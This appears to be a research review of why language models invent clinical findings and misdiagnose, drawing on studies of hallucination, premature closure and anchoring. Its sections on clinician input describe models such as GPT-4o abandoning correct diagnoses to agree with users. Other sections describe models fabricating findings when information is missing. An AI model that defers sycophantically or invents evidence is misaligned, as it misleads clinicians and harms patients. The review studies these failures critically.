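Evidence about whether missing text leads models to invent findings is more limited. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) removed facts from conversations between doctors and patients to create summaries with hallucinated content. The purpose was to test software that detects hallucinations, not to estimate how often missing facts lead to inventions. If a model summarized the full conversation and a line was then deleted, the matching part of the summary would become unsupported even though the model had invented nothing. To test whether a model fills gaps, it has to write a new summary after the deletion.

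They also found that a detector's performance on these controlled examples did not reliably predict how well it caught natural hallucinations. This may be because many natural hallucinations do not arise from a missing fact. For instance, GPT-4's errors in Asgari and colleagues' notes included negated findings and mixed-up topics as well as fabrications.

Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, come closer to the necessary comparison. They gave four models 119 cases of a common lung cancer, using identical prompts with and without the evidence. Their index is the share of hallucination that the evidence removes:

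index = (rate without evidence − rate with evidence) ÷ rate without evidence

A model that hallucinates 80% of the time without evidence and 8% of the time with it scores 0.9. The actual scores ranged from 0.336 to 0.984, so at least one model stopped nearly all its hallucination when it had the evidence.

A model can score low because it ignores the evidence and hallucinates about as much with it as without it, or because it usually declines to answer without evidence and so has little hallucination to remove. If the second kind of model's hallucination rate falls from 12% to 8%, for example, it scores only 0.33. Gonehal and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4-mini's low score to appropriate refusal. Because the index mixes willingness to answer with use of the evidence, reports need to show the hallucination rates with and without evidence beside it.

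When the evidence was available, it supported between 81.9% and 93.2% of the models' claims. If every unsupported claim counted as a hallucination, no index could exceed 0.932, so the hallucination measure must exclude some unsupported claims. The excluded claims may include reasonable inferences, like those the raters marked in the study of transfer calls.

If the hypothesis is right, models should also invent little when the record is complete. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, report no detected clinical hallucinations in 135 letters asking American insurers to approve a treatment. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote letters for 45 fictional patients. The prompt included the diagnosis and its code, the requested drug and dose, and every earlier treatment with its outcome, but not the insurer's likely reasons for refusal.

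A count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2% of letters if the letters are independent. They may not be, since each patient appears three times, and the upper limit would then be somewhat higher. The larger weakness is that every letter was written from a full clinical history. Without a second set written from incomplete histories, the result can't show that completeness kept the models from inventing findings. A letter that mostly restates a tidy list of facts may be easier to write than an autopsy report.

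The administrative details provide a small test of how models handle missing data, and the results are mixed. The letters often lacked billing codes for procedures and a requested length of approval, although insurers expect both. A model with a strong tendency to complete the document should have produced plausible codes. However, full marks required a date, the physician's details and a signature block, and the prompt that Awan and Raza describe supplied none of these. Claude got full marks on 44 of 45 letters, so it must have used placeholders or made up the details. A count of clinical hallucinations would not show which.

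### Requested formats and reasonable inferences

Models may also invent findings because they are following the requested format, which would explain much of the same behavior as gap-filling. A model asked for a report with a toxicology section may write something there because the user requested that section. Instructions clearly have an effect, since adding them raised the rate of invented images to between 90% and 100%. But the models in Asadi and colleagues' basic test had no form to complete, and they still invented images most of the time. Vohra's form allowed an empty diagnosis, so Claude could have followed the format without naming melanoma. The prior authorization letters also show that a request for a complete document does not always produce one.

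Legitimate inference explains correct answers better than it explains invented evidence. A written case can justify diagnosing electrodes on the skin, but not describing where they appear on a blank image. The distinction between inference and invention is less clear for written records. If the autopsy report states that the hospital ruled out poisoning, a model may reasonably conclude that some test was negative, but it can't infer which substances the laboratory tested for, or when.

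### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could take autopsy files that contain a toxicology result and remove the result from some copies. To rule out legitimate inference, they would keep only files in which pathologists who saw the rest of the record could predict the removed result no better than by guessing from how common it is. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares real images with blank, scrambled and missing ones, and with images that closely resemble the right one. Researchers could adapt this design to written records by comparing files that have the real result, an empty toxicology heading, no mention of toxicology, a note that nobody took a sample, or another patient's result.

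Each model would write several reports from every version. The researchers would then vary one part of the request at a time.

| Explanation | Change that should reduce invented results | Result the model should invent |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap-filling** | A note in the record that nobody took a sample | The commonest result in similar reports |
| **Reward for answering** | A stated penalty for errors and none for abstention | The model's best guess |
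| **Demographic stereotype** | Removal of age, sex and race | One that changes with the patient's description |
| **Obedience to format** | Permission to write "not available" under the heading | Any result that fits the heading |
| **Legitimate inference** | Removal of the clues that point to the result | The one that the clues support |

Gap-filling and reward for answering are the hardest causes to distinguish, because the most common result, which a model would use to fill a gap, is often also its best guess. Comparing the same model before and after the later stage of training would help. If gap-filling comes from imitating text, the model should already invent results after pretraining. If the reward for answering is the cause, the rate should rise when training starts to reward correct answers and give no credit for abstaining, and fall when training penalizes errors instead. Researchers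 could run both kinds of training on copies of one open model, which would also avoid comparing models from different companies.

Samples would have to be larger than in most studies so far. A simple comparison needs about 200 independent reports in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in fabrication from 20% to 10% of reports.

Graders would also need to mark the diagnosis in every report. Toxicology should matter to the cause of death in only half the files. If removing the toxicology result led to inventions in both halves but more wrong diagnoses only where toxicology mattered, the next step would be to correct the invented result and ask again. If the model then kept the same wrong diagnosis, it would have a problem that gap-filling does not explain.

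## What goes wrong in diagnostic reasoning when nothing is invented?

Capable models usually get a diagnosis wrong because they overlook or misread something in the record. Yang and colleagues classified 928 wrong answers to their gastrointestinal cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored a key clue in 39.1% of its errors and misinterpreted one in 54.7%, and none of its errors came from a lack of medical knowledge. GPT-4o mostly ignored clues (72.9%). Lack of knowledge was common only among the weaker models, and it accounted for 32.3% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's errors. The categories did not include fabrication, and some of these answers will also have contained invented findings. But Claude fabricated in only about a fifth of all its responses, so roughly four in five of its wrong diagnoses probably contained no fabrication.

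### Four routes to the same wrong answer

Suppose a model attributes the death of the man with the blocked artery to epilepsy. It may have closed prematurely, settling on epilepsy at the first line of his history without considering the autopsy. It may have anchored, keeping an early suggestion despite later evidence. For example, the user's message might begin "probably a seizure", and the model keeps that diagnosis after reading about the clot. If the model receives the case piece by piece, it may never request the heart findings. Or it may read everything and still match the case to a familiar pattern, because a person with epilepsy who collapses and dies resembles many published cases of sudden death in epilepsy.

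All four routes lead to the same final diagnosis, and none requires a false fact. To tell them apart, researchers have to control what the model reads, when it reads it, and whether anyone suggests an answer.

### Incomplete lists of possible diagnoses

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, took 21 models through 29 published teaching cases in stages. At each stage the models answered questions with one or more correct options, first about which diseases could explain the symptoms, then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. Medical students marked the answers against the published key. According to HealthDay (2026), every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions and less than 40% of those on the final diagnosis. (The results section of the paper is slightly more cautious about the first figure,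 which it says the models "often" exceeded.)

A model failed a question unless its answer was fully correct, so leaving out one correct disease or adding one wrong one was enough. This rule makes questions with many options much harder. If a model judges each option correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, its chance of failing a question with k options is

1 − qᵏ

If a question requires every option to be judged correctly, a model that is right about 75% of options would fail 82% of questions with six options but only 44% of those with two. These option counts are hypothetical, but a differential diagnosis by nature has several correct answers, while a final diagnosis often has one.

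All-or-nothing marking therefore inflates the 80% figure, and probably the gap between the two stages. According to Peter Attia MD, a physician's health website, accuracy with partial credit is around 75% for differential diagnosis and about 85–95% for final diagnosis and management. In Rao and colleagues' regression, the gap between differential and final diagnosis is 21 percentage points. That is still a substantial weakness, but much smaller than the failure rates suggest.

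Partial credit probably also explains the claim in Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, that every model reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. A model that answers 70% of questions perfectly and gets two-thirds of the credit on the rest has an accuracy of 90% and a failure rate of 30%. The release doesn't specify which measure it used. It also reports that the models received the next stage's information even after failing the differential, so a good final score doesn't show that a model could have reached the diagnosis by itself.

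Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. Their failure rate can't establish this, because it counts listing too many diseases as a failure, just like listing too few, and listing too many is nearly the opposite of collapsing prematurely. The study also had one student mark each response and left optional reasoning settings off. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), the general practitioner Susana Manso García adds that the models may have been trained on these public cases. Memorized outcomes would have helped most with the final diagnosis.

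Rao and colleagues also didn't compare the models with doctors, who find the start of a case harder too. In a study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with physicians on 76 emergency department cases. At initial triage, when the least information was available, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0–55.3% for physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates. These results are compatible with Rao and colleagues' findings, since a model can include the right disease in its list and still omit alternatives that a careful doctor would want to rule out. But they make it hard to argue that models are generally worse than doctors when information is scarce.

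### Answering too soon

More direct evidence of premature closure comes from cases where a model should wait or decline to answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from about 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models still chose an answer 55–81% of the time on one question set and 53–82% on the other. However, choosing the best remaining option may be sensible when an exam question is faulty. The models also gave inappropriate answers to 30% of 861 open-ended health questions, on average, and to 78% of 191 that physicians had written to trick them. Handler and colleagues define premature closure broadly enough to include answering when a model should refuse, so these rates cover more than diagnoses made too early.

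Bedi also led an earlier study that replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the only right choice. The model can still answer correctly, but not by picking the familiar answer. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* presents the test as evidence of pattern matching. The word "just" in that title is too strong, because a model could reason well about the patient and still tend to avoid an option that names no disease.

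*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave models psychiatric cases in stages and compared the timing of their diagnoses with the point at which experts judged the evidence sufficient. When the prompt did not mention abstaining, the vast majority of the models' diagnoses came before that point. When the prompt did mention it, far fewer came too early, but the models missed many diagnoses. The prompt seems mainly to have changed how much evidence the models required before answering, rather than how well they understood that evidence.

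### Asking for too little, or misjudging what is there

A model that stops gathering evidence early might have reached the right diagnosis with more evidence, or it might have misjudged that evidence too. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 32 models and 20 new cases, nearly all of them blood cancers. Models requested information one item at a time over three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the stage when genetic results were available. After each round they gave a diagnosis, a differential and a treatment plan. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini compared these answers with an expert's, giving full marks for a correct item and half marks for a partly correct one.

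Mean diagnostic accuracy was 66.6% with half marks included, but only about 45% of the diagnoses were fully correct. Differential reasoning averaged 43.6% and was the weakest component for every model. These scores are better evidence of missing alternatives than Rao and colleagues' scores, because listing extra diseases did not lower a score unless the list was very long. Low scores must therefore come mostly from alternatives that were absent, wrong or imprecise. Braitsch and colleagues caution that differentials are the most subjective part of their benchmark.

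The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 26% in the last, when genetic findings often determine the exact diagnosis and treatment. Models that obtained more information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69 across 32 models (95% confidence interval about 0.45 to 0.84). According to the results section, that score also includes the differential and treatment, so it is broader than the "diagnostic accuracy" reported in the abstract.

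Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation doesn't prove this, since a more capable model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better. Models that asked more also didn't always score higher. GLM 4.7 made 5.6 requests per round and scored 50.3% overall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 4.3 and scored 64.8%. To measure how much poor questioning lowers accuracy, the same models would also have to diagnose the same cases with all the information supplied. Zhan and colleagues made that comparison on different cases, and accuracy fell when the models had to ask for information.

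*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) more cleanly separates gathering evidence from weighing it. The researchers took cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early and showed the model the evidence up to the point where an annotator judged there was enough to choose among ten candidate diseases, leaving out its earlier answer. Given the evidence it had failed to wait for, the model ranked the correct disease first in 49.2–78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. In the rest, it still preferred a wrong disease, which is a failure of weighing. Because the models were given a list of candidates, they didn't have to think of the disease themselves, so the results are weak evidence about incomplete differentials.

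A model can fail to give proper weight to a result it already has. In one of Braitsch and colleagues' leukemia cases, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale reported that a sensitive test still detected the disease, but described the patient as in remission. The expert's diagnosis was molecular failure, meaning that treatment had not cleared the leukemia at the level such tests can detect. Asking for more information would not have corrected the error, because the model had already reported the decisive finding.

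The study's evidence of anchoring is weaker. Of 323 diagnoses that were wrong or only partly correct in the first round, 65.6% were still not fully correct in the third. Braitsch and colleagues say that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but 49.2% of correct ones persisted, so the ratio is only about 1.3. The expected answer also became more specific between rounds. In one case it changed from myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder, to a specific subtype of acute myeloid leukemia. Models that switched to acute myeloid leukemia but missed the full subtype were scored as getting worse, even though they had changed their first diagnosis. Others may have missed a subtype because they never requested the genetic results.

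Invented information was rare in the models' written reasoning, which is important for deciding whether fabrication and diagnostic failures have separate causes. Claude Opus 4.6 searched 1,008 records of this reasoning, from 17 models, for invented findings and several types of faulty thinking. It found errors of any listed type in only 8.8%, although more than half of all diagnoses in the study were not fully correct. Models can therefore often diagnose imperfectly while apparently inventing little. But Claude was also one of the models under test, and the researchers checked only 50 of its assessments. The format may also have discouraged fabrication, since a model that lacked a result could request it. The paper's claim that premature closure and anchoring are the dominant failures also calls for caution, because those labels apply to only a small share of the records.

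### Following a clinician's suggestion

The best evidence of anchoring comes from *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that varied a clinician's suggestions on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers tested 21 versions of eight models, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each version analyzed every case 20 times alone, 20 times with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a misleading list. The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The researchers instructed the models to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

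| | Average change in how often the model listed the correct diagnosis | Range across versions | Versions with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert context** | +20.4 points | +9.2 to +44.2 | 21 of 21 |
| **Misleading context** | −5.4 points | +0.2 to −29.8 | 14 of 21 |

Both averages cover all 21 versions, so the 5.4-point loss is not the average for the 14 that got significantly worse. They measure whether the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the list, not whether the model ranked it first. The gain from expert context is hard to interpret because the expert's list contained the answer, so a model could appear to reason better by copying the whole list. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. Copying was clearly common, since the share of responses with at least three diagnoses from the expert's list rose from 65.8% to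 93.5%.

The loss is easier to interpret. The patient's record stayed the same and the clinician stated no false finding, yet the models more often left out a diagnosis they would have listed on their own. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its reasoning mode off and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. The models may have seen some of these published cases in training, which would probably have helped them keep the correct diagnosis. If so, the true effect of misleading context could be larger.

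Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models after they had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one in 97.0% of conversations and accepted a correction in 100%. It evidently yielded to the clinician almost regardless of who was right. GPT-5 became much more resistant as its reasoning setting increased. The rate at which it gave up correct diagnoses fell from 45.7% to 6.2%, but the rate at which it accepted corrections also fell, from 86.4% to 26.3%. Better judgment would mean rejecting bad suggestions and accepting good ones, so resistance to bad suggestions is not enough to show it.

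### Tests of the proposed causes

Braitsch and colleagues suggest that models ask for too little information because they learn mainly from finished cases. A published case report usually presents the decisive test result without showing how a doctor decided to order the test. The idea is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it. They also offer a rival explanation, that models handle information less well as a conversation gets longer, which would also predict fewer requests in the final round. Researchers could separate the two by starting the last round as a new conversation with a short summary. If the models then asked for as much as they did earlier, conversation length would be the better explanation. The psychiatric results suggest that training on finished cases can't be the whole cause, since changing the prompt was enough to make models wait longer.

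Another proposed cause is that what a model has already written shapes what it writes next. Once it has written "sudden death in epilepsy", it may keep arguing for that diagnosis instead of reconsidering it. If so, considering the alternatives before answering should help. In Rao and colleagues' study, models designed for reasoning scored higher than the others, but they differed in many other ways and still had trouble with differential diagnosis. GPT-5 provides a better comparison because the same model was tested with reasoning on and off. Without any clinician's input, it listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of Lopez and colleagues' simulations with reasoning off and in up to 82.5% with it on. However, the "thinking" models in ClinMM-Bench were worse at diagnosis than their ordinary counterparts. A more direct test would give a model the same evidence and ask it to name a diagnosis either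 before or after discussing the findings.

Deference to the user has the strongest experimental support, because Lopez and colleagues changed the clinician's input while keeping the case and the model the same. When the clinician began by admitting uncertainty, GPT-5 recovered the diagnoses it had missed because of misleading context. This suggests that both the clinician's list and the clinician's apparent confidence had influenced the model. Lopez and colleagues attribute this deference to later training that rewards agreeable answers for ordinary consumers, but they did not compare models before and after such training. Deference also cannot explain the early diagnoses and missing alternatives in the blood cancer cases, where no clinician had suggested an answer.

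## Could one cause produce both failures?

The most plausible single cause that could produce both failures is a tendency to follow familiar associations instead of the evidence in the record. Some experiments suggest that this tendency leads models to wrong answers, and in different experiments it seems to influence which findings they invent. But in the gastrointestinal cases, where raters checked the same responses for both failures, the failures occurred together only slightly more often than chance would predict.

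### Hallucination as faulty reasoning

If most hallucinations came from faulty reasoning, fabrication and misdiagnosis would largely be the same problem. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) seems to support that premise. Its November 2025 revision attributes 64–72% of the hallucinations that physicians audited to errors in reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in medical knowledge. A model that confuses the order of events could put a false date in a summary and, for the same reason, blame the wrong drug for a symptom.

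The physicians had to infer these causes from what the models wrote. The first version of the paper describes a similar audit, in which seven annotators with medical degrees or similar expertise read five models' answers about 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They sorted each hallucination into one of 11 types, such as an unsupported medication or a contradicted fact, and rated the risk to the patient. These types don't identify causes, so a wrong date counts as an unsupported time whether the model misread the sequence, copied the date from another line or made it up. If the later audit started from similar labels, someone had to guess the cause from the kind of mistake. The annotators also often disagreed about the types, with an average overlap of 0.272 on an index where 1 means identical labels.

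A bigger problem is that the paper defines hallucination broadly enough to include reasoning errors. The revised version counts "logically inconsistent" output as hallucination, and the first version counts any misleading medical content. One of its categories is "diagnostic hallucination", illustrated by a model that diagnoses pneumonia when the laboratory results don't fit. A misdiagnosis is therefore a hallucination by definition, and faulty reasoning is its obvious cause.

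Suppose an audit finds 100 hallucinations, of which 68 are wrong inferences from recorded findings and 32 are invented findings. Even if faulty reasoning caused none of the 32 inventions, the share of hallucinations attributed to reasoning would still be 68%. To support a shared cause, Kim and colleagues would need to report the share of invented findings alone that they attribute to reasoning.

Fabrication also has causes other than faulty reasoning and missing knowledge, including gap-filling and the reward for answering. A model that invents a negative toxicology screen may know a lot about toxicology and may not have inferred the result from anything. An auditor who had to choose between faulty reasoning and missing knowledge would probably call this a reasoning error.

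The first version's results for individual tasks are better evidence of a link. GPT-4o had high hallucination rates when it put events in order (24.6%), interpreted laboratory results (18.7%) and proposed diagnoses (22.0%). OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rates of 0.5% or less on all three tasks. But the results cover only five models, and the rates for diagnosis don't measure diagnostic accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate for diagnosis was 0%, yet it misdiagnosed about half the time in the gastrointestinal cases.

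### Familiar associations that override the evidence

Enalapril, a blood pressure drug, is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that often cause a dry cough. HLTH (2026), a trade source, describes a test in which a patient's cough began before she took her first dose. Some models still identified the drug as the cause and advised her to stop taking it. Some wrongly inferred that she had started the drug before the cough, while Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the correct order but did not apply it. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* attributes the error to the familiar link between the drug and the symptom outweighing the order of events.

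This is one short case, and the explanation is an interpretation of the models' answers. It does show how a single association might produce both a false statement about the patient and a wrong diagnosis. (The false timeline contradicts the record, so it is strictly a misstatement and not a fabrication.)

The argument is easiest to see with odds. A careful reader starts with the odds that past experience suggests and adjusts them for the evidence:

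odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

In the hypothetical case of the man with epilepsy and a blocked artery, suppose that, based on medical texts alone, sudden death in epilepsy is four times as likely as coronary thrombosis. If the autopsy findings are 100 times as likely after a thrombosis as after sudden death in epilepsy, the odds become 25 to 1 in favor of thrombosis. A model that gives the findings no weight stays at 4 to 1 in favor of sudden death in epilepsy. The same fault could lead the model to report a negative toxicology screen when the record contains no toxicology result, if it gives more weight to what autopsy reports usually contain than to the missing result.

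Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, develop a formal version of this idea. In their account, a model picks out a cue in the prompt, retrieves a relation that usually goes with the cue, and answers from that relation. When a familiar shortcut competes with the path that the prompt supports, they derive approximately

P(shortcut answer) ÷ P(right answer) ≥ (frequency of shortcut path ÷ frequency of right path) × (confidence on shortcut path ÷ confidence on right path)

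If a shortcut to the wrong answer is nine times as common in the training text as the correct reasoning, and the model is equally confident whichever it follows, the wrong answer is at least about nine times as probable as the right one. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 meters away because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

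However, the derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. It therefore shows what happens if a model ignores the evidence, but does not show that models do ignore it. Hu and colleagues say the assumption suits cues that rarely appear together in training. A model that has often seen both cues together may have learned which one matters, so testing is needed to determine whether the theory applies to a particular clinical case.

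Their test, TrapQA, is not medical. In its larger part, the model must choose between two similar scientists after reading a biography that broadly fits both and one fact that rules out exactly one of them. Hu and colleagues put 2,925 of these questions to eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search. When the questions identified the candidates only by name, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The researchers also asked about the relevant facts separately. Many errors remained even when the model answered those questions correctly, so lack of knowledge can't explain all of them.

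Guessing might explain some of these errors. Each question has two possible answers, so a model that knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would have an error rate near 37%. Guesses should be split evenly between the two scientists, whereas shortcuts should favor the one more strongly associated with the description.

On a smaller set of 500 everyday questions, including some like the car wash problem, Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The constraint that determined the answer was in the prompt, so these errors are harder to attribute to missing knowledge.

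Hu and colleagues call all these errors hallucinations, but a wrong choice between two options is much closer to a misdiagnosis than to a fabrication. The format doesn't let the model invent a finding or abstain. TrapQA therefore supports only the half of the argument for a shared cause that concerns misdiagnosis.

Vohra's experiment with missing images gives some evidence for the other half. But in that experiment, familiar associations were better at explaining which disease a model invented than whether it invented one at all. That would mean the two failures only partly share their causes.

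The lack of overlap between the two errors in the gastrointestinal cases does not rule out this shared cause. Suppose familiar associations take over in 40 of 100 responses and produce an invented finding each time. The diagnosis is right in 30 of those responses, because the patient has the typical disease, and wrong in the other 10. In the remaining 60 responses, the model invents nothing but gets the diagnosis wrong 15 times for other reasons. A quarter of the diagnoses are then wrong whether or not the response contains a fabrication, so the two errors are uncorrelated even though one cause produced every fabrication and 10 of the 25 misdiagnoses.

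This defense works best when the familiar answer is usually right. Yang, Li and colleagues chose difficult cases, where the familiar answer is probably wrong more often, so a strong shared tendency should have produced more overlap than they found.

### When information is missing

Missing information could also lead to both failures. If a record lacks a toxicology result, the model may fabricate one and has less evidence for a diagnosis.

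For *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians prepared five versions of each of 40 rare cases, with progressively less information: the full account, one without the name of the diagnosis, one that also lacked the strongest clue, one that lacked the two strongest clues, and one with most of the telling details removed or made vague. Doctors scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 on seven qualities. On the vaguest versions, diagnostic precision fell to 0.453, while GPT-4o-mini's score for communication stayed at 0.881. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% (38 of the 40 cases) to 32.5% (13 cases). If the 95.0% comes from the full accounts, the fall is exaggerated, because those accounts could still name the diagnosis.

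A high communication score shows that an answer was clear, but not that the model filled gaps with invented findings. The study reports a "hallucination approval rate", but this is the share of clinically incorrect outputs that an automated judge passed. One of the seven scores, for how well an answer used the evidence, might fall when a model invented a finding, but it would also fall when the model misread a real one.

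A model can be less accurate on a vaguer case without reasoning badly. When the clue that identifies a rare disease is missing, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes diagnose a more common one. The drop in accuracy reflects poor reasoning only to the extent that a good doctor would have done better with the same information.

Some results also don't fit the idea that missing information causes the misdiagnoses. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model with medical training, reached 92.5% accuracy at the level of detail where it did best, but used its knowledge unreliably in long accounts. Ajmal M. and colleagues suggest that competing details distracted it. In one case, its reasoning contained the clues for pyloric atresia (a blockage at the outlet of the stomach), but its final answer was duodenal atresia (a blockage in the first part of the small intestine). Adding information would not necessarily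 correct an error like this. The abstract reports a 68.6% rate of mismatches between reasoning and answer but doesn't give the denominator.

Missing data can also change a model's judgment even when the model invents nothing. In *Mind the data gap*, Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025) had ten models use laboratory results to predict whether hospital patients would die in hospital, stay more than seven days or return within 30 days. Some prompts left out tests that nobody had done. Others listed them as "not measured during observation window", and some told the model to consider why they were missing. Doctors order tests partly because of what they suspect, so a missing test can be a clue. For example, the lack of a toxicology screen might mean that nobody suspected poisoning.

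In a study by Kobayashi and colleagues, a simple statistical model predicted better when it knew which tests were missing. Changing how the prompt handled missing tests made some language models' probabilities more accurate and others' less accurate. It could shift the mortality predictions of Qwen 3 14B by more than 16% and those of GPT-OSS 20B by more than 11%. Larger models tended to benefit more, but that trend was not statistically significant. The results raise the possibility that a note saying "no sample taken" could stop a model from inventing a result and still make its judgment worse, although the study measured neither fabrication nor diagnosis.

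The same trigger can cause both failures through different mechanisms, so fixing one failure may not fix the other. For example, when a report's toxicology section is empty, a model may write "negative" because such sections usually contain a result. The missing result also leaves the model without the evidence it needs to rule out poisoning.

Researchers could test whether the two failures have separate causes by removing different kinds of information from case files. Some files would lose a routine result that has its own heading but no bearing on the diagnosis. Others would lose a decisive detail that no standard heading calls for, such as a witness's remark about chest pain. If the mechanisms are separate, removing the routine result should mainly increase fabrication, and removing the remark should mainly increase misdiagnosis. If either removal increased both failures by similar amounts,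 a shared mechanism would be more likely.

### Whether one failure leads to the other

The two failures could also be linked without a common cause if one leads to the other. A model that settles on epilepsy too early may invent a witnessed seizure to support the diagnosis. Or it may invent the seizure first and choose epilepsy because of it. The finished report could be identical in both cases, but experiments should give different results depending on which failure came first.

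| Experiment | Diagnosis leads to invention | Invention leads to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Make the model argue for another disease** | The invented findings change to fit it | The invented findings stay much the same |
| **Correct the invention and ask again** | The diagnosis stays the same | The diagnosis often changes |
| **Ask for the findings before any diagnosis** | Fewer inventions | About as many inventions |
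| **Compare right and wrong diagnoses** | Inventions accompany both, but wrong diagnoses may need more of them | Inventions mainly accompany wrong diagnoses |

In the gastrointestinal cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a wrong diagnosis in 51.1% of responses and fabricated findings in 21.3%. Even if every fabrication had caused a misdiagnosis, fabrication would explain at most 42% of the wrong diagnoses. The two errors were nearly independent, so they probably occurred together in only about 11% of responses. That is roughly a fifth of the wrong diagnoses, and some of those would have been wrong even without the fabrication.

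The opposite sequence, in which the diagnosis comes first, fits these cases better because the fabricated details often supported the diagnosis the model had chosen. It also fits GPT-5 mini's description of electrodes on a blank image. But if a model invents support for right and wrong diagnoses alike, then committing to any diagnosis causes the fabrication, and a model that diagnosed better might invent just as much. Better diagnosis would reduce fabrication only if wrong diagnoses needed more invented support because the record supports them less. In that case, the two errors should have occurred together more often than they did.

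Tests on medical images provide some evidence that mistaken findings mislead diagnoses. *ClinHallu* contains 7,031 questions about medical images, each with a checked chain of reasoning in three stages, which are recognizing what is in the image, recalling medical knowledge, and combining the two. The researchers replace one stage of a model's reasoning with a correct version and check whether the final answer changes. They report that errors in recognition and recall carry over into later reasoning. However, recognition errors include misreading a real shadow as well as inventing one. A correct description may also nearly give away the diagnosis, so an improved answer doesn't prove that the original description caused the mistake.

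Other answers barely depend on the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* describes an audit that altered X-rays and checked whether nine systems changed their answers. If a model gives the same diagnosis after the relevant part of an image is altered, its description of that part probably did not determine the diagnosis. Both sequences could therefore occur in the same model, depending on how much the question already suggests the answer.

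### Evidence from inside models

Similar error rates can have different causes. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) found this in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* when they examined the internal activity of three models, now old, with six to seven billion parameters. The models completed factual sentences such as "The capital city of France is". To do this, a model first retrieves information about France, mainly in its lower layers, and then selects the relevant item in its upper layers.

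Yu and colleagues called an error a retrieval failure if the right answer never ranked in the top 1% of possible words while the model was processing the subject, and a selection failure otherwise. Retrieval failures made up 22.1% of errors in Llama-2, 30.2% in Pythia and 67.3% in GPT-J. Pythia and GPT-J were almost equally accurate (24.8% and 26.6%), but most of Pythia's errors were selection failures and most of GPT-J's were retrieval failures.

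A cutoff at 1% will always divide errors into two groups, so the division is weak evidence of separate causes. Better evidence comes from an experiment that swapped individual internal states between runs where the model preferred the wrong answer and runs where it preferred the right one. The states that mattered most came from different parts of the model for the two kinds of error. The two routes to error are not fully independent, though, because the model must retrieve something useful before it can select from it.

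Selection failures often occurred when the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. This resembles the shortcut Hu and colleagues describe. Retrieval failures mostly involved obscure subjects, so strong associations are less likely to explain them. Even errors about simple facts may therefore need more than one explanation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a different mechanism. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to decline questions about people by default, and that internal features responding to familiar names suppress this tendency. When they artificially activated those features for an unknown name, the model made up an answer. They suggest that hallucination can happen naturally when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model doesn't know the fact in question. Extending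 this to clinical records is speculative, but something similar could happen with a missing toxicology screen, because a model knows a lot about such screens in general and nothing about this patient's.

Nguyen and colleagues continued this line of research in their 2026 work on answering and abstaining, but their questions were not clinical either. Ben-Levi and colleagues came closer to diagnosis with their classifiers for radiology answers, but did not locate the source of wrong diagnoses.

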